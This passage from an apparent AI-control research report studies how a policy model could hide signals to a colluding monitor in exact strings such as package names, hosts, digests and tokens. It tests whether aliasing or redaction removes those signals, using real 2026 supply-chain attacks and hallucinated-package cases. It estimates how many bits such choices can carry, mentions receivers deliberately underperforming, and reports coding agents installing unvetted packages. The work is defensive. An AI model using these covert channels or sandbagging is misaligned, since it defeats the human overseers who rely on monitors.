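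This method does not require knowing what an innocent text looks like. It can therefore detect even the statistically undetectable signals that Hopper and colleagues proved possible, provided they change how well the receiver answers the question.

#### When unchanged numbers give the answer away

The gap depends heavily on the question and on what the encoding leaves unchanged. Anwar and colleagues encoded the words in worked solutions to mathematics problems by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, but left the numbers as they were. Even with every word encoded, the normalised gap was at most 0.15, because the sentinel could usually find the answer from the numbers and equations. When the researchers wrote the numbers out as words before encoding, the gap reached 1 for a sentinel of equal ability.

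They then asked whether the text mentioned that the model was under evaluation. This information was only in the words, so the gap grew sharply as they encoded more of the text, even though the numbers were still readable.

A paraphrased transcript with its exact strings unchanged is similar to the encoded solutions with their numbers unchanged. The unchanged part may be short, but it can contain all the evidence an honest monitor needs or all of the signal a colluding monitor is looking for.

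### Testing an aliasing scheme with the gap

To apply this method to aliases, developers would need to ask two questions. They would test whether a treatment removes hidden signals by asking for a hidden fact that affects only the policy's choice among equivalent strings. They would test whether it preserves the evidence a monitor needs by asking whether the action in the transcript is harmful.

The table shows how the results might look, with invented figures in percentage points.

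| Measurement | Original strings | Blanked strings | Successful aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's gain on the hidden fact | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentinel's gain on the hidden fact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentinel's gain on harmfulness | 30 | 5 | 29 |

Blanking would score as highly as the aliases on the gap alone, so the last row is essential. Developers should also use the plain gap instead of the normalised one, because if the aliases work, the receiver gains nothing from the transcript and calculating the normalised gap would require dividing by zero.

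A gap of zero can also mean that everyone understands the signal. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write loan summaries whose tone hinted at the right decision. An ordinary model used the tone at least as well as the trained one, so the gap was not positive, even though the summaries still conveyed the hint. A colluding monitor could act on such a signal whether or not other readers understood it, so developers testing for collusion should check that the receiver's own gain falls to zero.

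Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap without changing the receiver's answers. It nearly eliminated the gap by making the hidden content understandable to the sentinel. This is useful when the aim is to see what a model is thinking, but the receiver could still use the information. Aliases instead take the information away from both the receiver and the sentinel.

The test can produce a positive gap when nothing is hidden, either because the sentinel is less capable than the receiver or because the format is unfamiliar. In the loan experiment, one sentinel's accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it first rewrote the summary in its own style. Developers should therefore make sure that the sentinel understands aliases before testing them. An untrusted receiver might also give wrong answers deliberately to make the gap look small. Developers can reduce this risk by training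 their own receiver on transcripts in which they control the choice of strings.

A monitor's verdict can also depend on meaningless strings without any collusion. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol's choice of which requests to send for human review depended on the requests' arbitrary identifiers. So if verdicts change when developers swap equivalent strings, the cause may be an accident rather than a hidden signal. Aliases that hide the difference between the strings would help in either case.

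Finally, a gap of zero covers only the receivers and questions that developers have tried. Another model might find a pattern that the first receiver missed. Counting the residual choice avoids this problem, because zero bits leave nothing for any reader to find. But the count misses any choice that the developers did not list. If a receiver still gains from the transcript after a count of zero, the developers have overlooked a choice, so the two methods complement each other.

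Anwar and colleagues used the gap to compare and train paraphrasers, but did not apply it to aliases. Hale measured only errors in identifiers and totals, and Noirot Ferrand and colleagues measured only detection, coverage and cost, so there is no measurement of how much hidden information either replacement scheme removes.

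## Observation of real attacks and deployed agents

A software supply-chain attack puts harmful code into software that people already download, so the harmful download looks like any other. Three such attacks in spring 2026 show that telling the two apart can depend on one exact string. People, not AI agents, carried out these attacks, but a monitor would have faced the same problem if the agent it was watching had installed the affected software while it contained the harmful code.

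### Three supply-chain attacks

On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library with 100 million weekly downloads, on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. According to SafeDep's *axios Compromised*, the first version changed no JavaScript source file. It removed one script and added `plain-crypto-js` as a dependency, so npm installed that package automatically along with axios. Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026) describes `plain-crypto-js` as an imitation of the legitimate `crypto-js`. The malicious package gave the attacker remote control of the machine it was installed on.

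Socket, a security company, flagged `plain-crypto-js` with an automated malware scan about six minutes after its malicious version appeared. The name was most useful after that, when others could use it to recognise the attack without analysing the code. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, identifies the attack by two axios versions and the name of this dependency.

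Twelve days before the axios attack, attackers used stolen credentials to compromise Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maintainer Aqua Security, reports that they redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of a component that runs Trivy in automated builds. A version tag normally points to one commit, a saved state of the code with its own hash. Users' build files still contained the same tag, but the tag now led to code that stole credentials and then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal.

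The stolen credentials went to a host under `aquasecurtiy[.]org`, which swaps two letters of the project's name, aquasecurity. (The brackets stop the address from working as a link.) A related attack on LiteLLM, a Python package, used `litellm[.]cloud`, while the project's real domain is litellm.ai. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the attackers registered the false domain one day before they published the malicious packages. Both false names use only ordinary Latin letters, so Unicode's test for look-alike characters would miss them. Counting changed letters would catch the first but not the second, where the project's name is correct and only the ending differs.

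In the third case, on 22 April, an attacker used valid Checkmarx credentials to replace the security company's KICS scanner on Docker Hub, a registry of packaged programs called images. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026) reports that five existing tags, including `latest`, then pointed to images with new digests. Docker began a review within about half an hour. It found no matching release from Checkmarx, and the image's origin record named a source repository that was one day old. Docker says it detected the attack from the combination of these signs rather than any one alone.

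The table assumes that trusted code recorded the relevant string in each case and shows what a monitor would have seen.

| String | Canonical form | Plain alias | Alias with evidence attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `plain-crypto-js` | The full name, next to axios's three usual dependencies | PACKAGE_4, a fourth dependency | First published less than a day ago; contains a popular package's name |
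| `aquasecurtiy[.]org` | The full name, including the swapped letters | HOST_2, one more host | Not a known host; one swap away from the project's name |
| Digest of the KICS image | All 64 digits, with nothing to compare them with | HASH_1 | Differs from the last recorded digest; no matching release |

A plain alias keeps very little here beyond the fact that axios has an extra dependency, which a monitor could notice only if it knew the usual number. Canonical form preserves both misleading names but doesn't help with the digest.

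The attributes also have to be defined and interpreted carefully. A near-miss test that allows one or two changed letters would miss `plain-crypto-js`, which is six characters longer than `crypto-js`. A changed digest is strong evidence of an attack when the tag is a numbered version, because such tags rarely move for good reasons, but weak evidence when the tag is `latest`, which is supposed to point to a new version after every release.

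Some plausible attributes would have misled the monitor. The attackers in the KICS case had valid credentials, so the attribute "from the usual publisher" would have been true but falsely reassuring. Aqua Security reports that GitHub displayed the word "Immutable" beside the redirected Trivy tags. If trusted code had copied that label into the transcript, the monitor would have had a reason to approve the malicious version. An attribute is safest when it depends on something the attacker doesn't control, such as a digest the company stored before the attack.

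#### Strings that never appear in the command

The table rests on a large assumption. An agent affected by the axios attack would have typed `npm install axios`, and npm's usual summary gives the number of packages added but not their names. The Trivy and KICS attacks also left users' commands unchanged. A monitor could therefore have missed all three attacks even with the complete original transcript. A monitor with aliases could have caught them if trusted code reported what each command fetched and which hosts the machine contacted.

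Trusted code also has to record these facts during the installation. Socket found that the axios malware replaced its own files with clean ones after running, so a later inspection would have found what looked like a normal copy of `crypto-js`.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that malware on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, mostly arrives as new packages, either under misspelled names or under names that the attacker shares with potential victims. This type is easier to see in the command than malware inserted into a popular package, as with LiteLLM. The command itself therefore probably contains the revealing name more often than the well-known attacks of 2026 suggest.

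For attacks on popular packages, the age of a release is useful evidence. The malicious LiteLLM releases were available for two hours and 32 minutes, during which people and programs downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI gives three days as an example of how long to wait before installing a new release, and CISA recommends seven days. Trusted code could therefore report whether a release is less than a week old.

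A lockfile also helps, but PyPI warns that a secure one must contain hashes as well as names and versions. The attribute "in lockfile" should therefore mean that the downloaded file's hash matches the one in the lockfile.

### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Anyone can register such a name and wait for someone to install it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* measured how often this happens with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Each model answered about 40,000 programming questions. The study checked the package names against the live registries and counted a name as invented if no such package existed when the model answered. It excluded a common source of error, names used in code for real packages that are registered under different names.

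Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions named packages that don't exist. In 2024, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%, so the gap between the two groups has closed, but the best models have hardly improved. The models had no tools in this test, so an agent that can search a package registry may do better. Newer models have also been released since.

*Names Can Hurt* found a higher rate in small models that people run on their own computers. A classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names, or 21.7%. Only half of the flagged names didn't exist, so about 11% of all the names were nonexistent. The others were registered packages with suspicious details, such as `skimage`, which resembles the established project `scikit-image`. A check that a package exists would have passed all of these.

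All five models in the larger study invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these were one edit away from a registered package. The study avoided a limit of two edits because that limit matched 81 of the 104 names and revealed little. The two registries together hold about five million names, so almost any short name is close to another one. Trusted code that looks for near misses should compare names with a list of popular packages, since comparing them with the whole registry would produce constant false alarms.

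Of 2,282 package names that models invented, people registered only 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Unit 42, a security research group, reports that models also invent plausible web domains that an attacker could register.

Agents invent package names often enough that these names can also carry a signal. If honest agents name a nonexistent package in 4% of package mentions, a policy that matches this rate can send an average of 0.24 bits per mention by choosing whether to name a real package or a nonexistent one. It can send more by choosing which nonexistent name to use, unless an alias replaces the name.

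### Coding agents led to the wrong package

In January 2026, a researcher at the security company Aikido registered `react-codeshift`, a package name that a language model had apparently made up by combining two real ones, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. By then, 237 code repositories contained instructions for AI agents to run it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces nearly all of these instructions to one original. The registered package was empty, but it still received one to four downloads a day after the initial wave from automated scanners had passed. Eriksen attributes these downloads to agents, which is plausible, although download counts don't identify who is downloading.

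A second group of researchers found better evidence of who was installing such packages. They examined files that websites provide to guide AI agents, on 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies. On 120 sites, these files referred to packages or domains that nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible causes, including human error, abandoned packages and documentation made up by a model.

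The researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that sent back a report when someone ran them. A report came from a Fortune 500 company's machine within an hour, and a few dozen more followed, according to *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026). The reports also identified the programs that had started the installations, including the coding agents Claude, Codex and Hermes.

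The agents in this second case were following a real company's documentation, so an honest explanation of their actions would have sounded reasonable. Their commands would also have been the same before the researchers registered the names, but the installation would have failed instead of running a stranger's code. The name is essential evidence because trusted code can use it to look up the owner, which the name alone doesn't reveal. With a plain alias, a monitor would see an agent install PACKAGE_1 as instructed. An attribute such as "first published yesterday, by someone other than the vendor" would give the monitor a reason to flag the installation.

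In a third case, the package was malicious. *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to install `function-color` on a customer's machine. Forever Security, which published the account, blocked the installation because the package was already known to be malicious. The name sounds like an ordinary programming tool, so a human or AI reader has little reason to suspect it.

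The package belonged to a campaign that, according to Forever Security, had gone unnoticed for roughly two years. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) dates the campaign's first package to August 2023 and counts eight packages. A waiting period of three or seven days offers little protection against malware that goes unnoticed for years. Comparing the package's name with a list did work, and trusted code can do this with the original name before it assigns an alias. The list can't help until someone has discovered the package, so developers should also rerun the comparison on stored transcripts as the list grows.

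#### Messages in directory names

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a package repository in July 2026, putting messages in directory names. These were readable messages between agents, not hidden signals to a monitor, but a scheme that replaced every invented directory name with a numeric alias would have hidden them from an honest monitor. Trusted code should therefore report directory names that are unusually long or contain sentences.

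### How deployed tools redact secrets

Agent tools and log programs already replace one kind of exact string, credentials, to prevent leaks. They differ in how much evidence they leave.

Credentials with a public format are the easiest to find. A classic personal access token for GitHub begins with `ghp_`, followed by 30 random letters and digits and a six-character checksum calculated from them. The prefix identifies the type of credential, and a program can use the checksum to reject lookalike strings without contacting GitHub. A mistyped or carelessly invented token will almost certainly fail this test, but anyone can calculate the checksum, so passing doesn't prove that GitHub issued the token.

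Some tools search for known values instead of formats. GitHub Actions, which ran the automated builds that the Trivy attack affected, replaces each registered secret in its logs with three asterisks. GitHub's documentation advises against storing structured data such as JSON as a secret, because redaction depends largely on an exact match. For the same reason, an encoded copy of a secret can stay readable unless someone registers that copy too.

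The OpenTelemetry Collector, a widely used program for processing logs, has a redaction component that searches for patterns supplied by its operator. It replaces each match with asterisks or, if the operator prefers, a hash. OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, comes with patterns for popular token prefixes, private keys and authorization headers like the one in line 7 of the example transcript. Its documentation in early 2026 described a rule that keeps the first six and last four characters of matches with at least 18 characters and hides shorter matches completely.

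The table applies these methods to a GitHub token that begins with `ghp_Ab` and ends with `9xYz`.

| Method | What a reader sees | Same label for each use of one secret? | Type visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | `***` | Yes, but other secrets share it | No |
| OpenTelemetry, asterisks | `****` | Yes, but other secrets share it | No |
| OpenTelemetry, hash | A hash of the token | Yes | No |
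| OpenClaw | `ghp_Ab...9xYz` | Yes, and other secrets rarely share it | Yes |

With either kind of asterisks, a monitor can see that the agent sent a secret, but not whether it used the same one twice. The hash and the shortened token both reveal reuse, but they also give the same token the same label in every transcript, which is the weakness of permanent pseudonyms discussed earlier.

GitHub Actions searches for known values, so it leaves a key readable if the agent made it up. A monitor can then distinguish the invented key from a registered secret, whereas a search by format would redact both. However, the policy can put any text in an invented key. The shortened form limits this to six visible characters after the fixed prefix `ghp_`. With 62 possible letters and digits for each character, an invented token can still carry up to 35.7 bits (log₂ 62⁶). Real tokens offer far less choice,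 because an agent usually has only one or two that work.

Unlike a typed alias, redaction alone also can't tell a monitor whether the credential went to the right place.

### Attacks that leave no report

Every attack described here became public because someone noticed it. Many of the accounts come from companies that sell security products, which have a reason to publicise their successes and to choose cases with a memorable false name. Nobody has a list of the attacks that went unnoticed, so we can't tell from these cases how often one string was the deciding evidence across all attacks.

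Collusion would be even harder to observe. If a hidden signal works, the monitor approves the harmful action and raises no alert, and a reviewer who later reads the transcript may see the signal only as an ordinary choice between two equivalent packages. The attacker behind `function-color` went unnoticed for about two years even though people were looking for malware. A policy that signals through equivalent strings would leave no malware for them to find.

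The lack of public cases is weak evidence that collusion is rare, because if it were common, some attempts would probably fail and attract attention. It is not evidence about successful attempts, because a monitor leaves the same record whether it misses an action by mistake or passes it deliberately.
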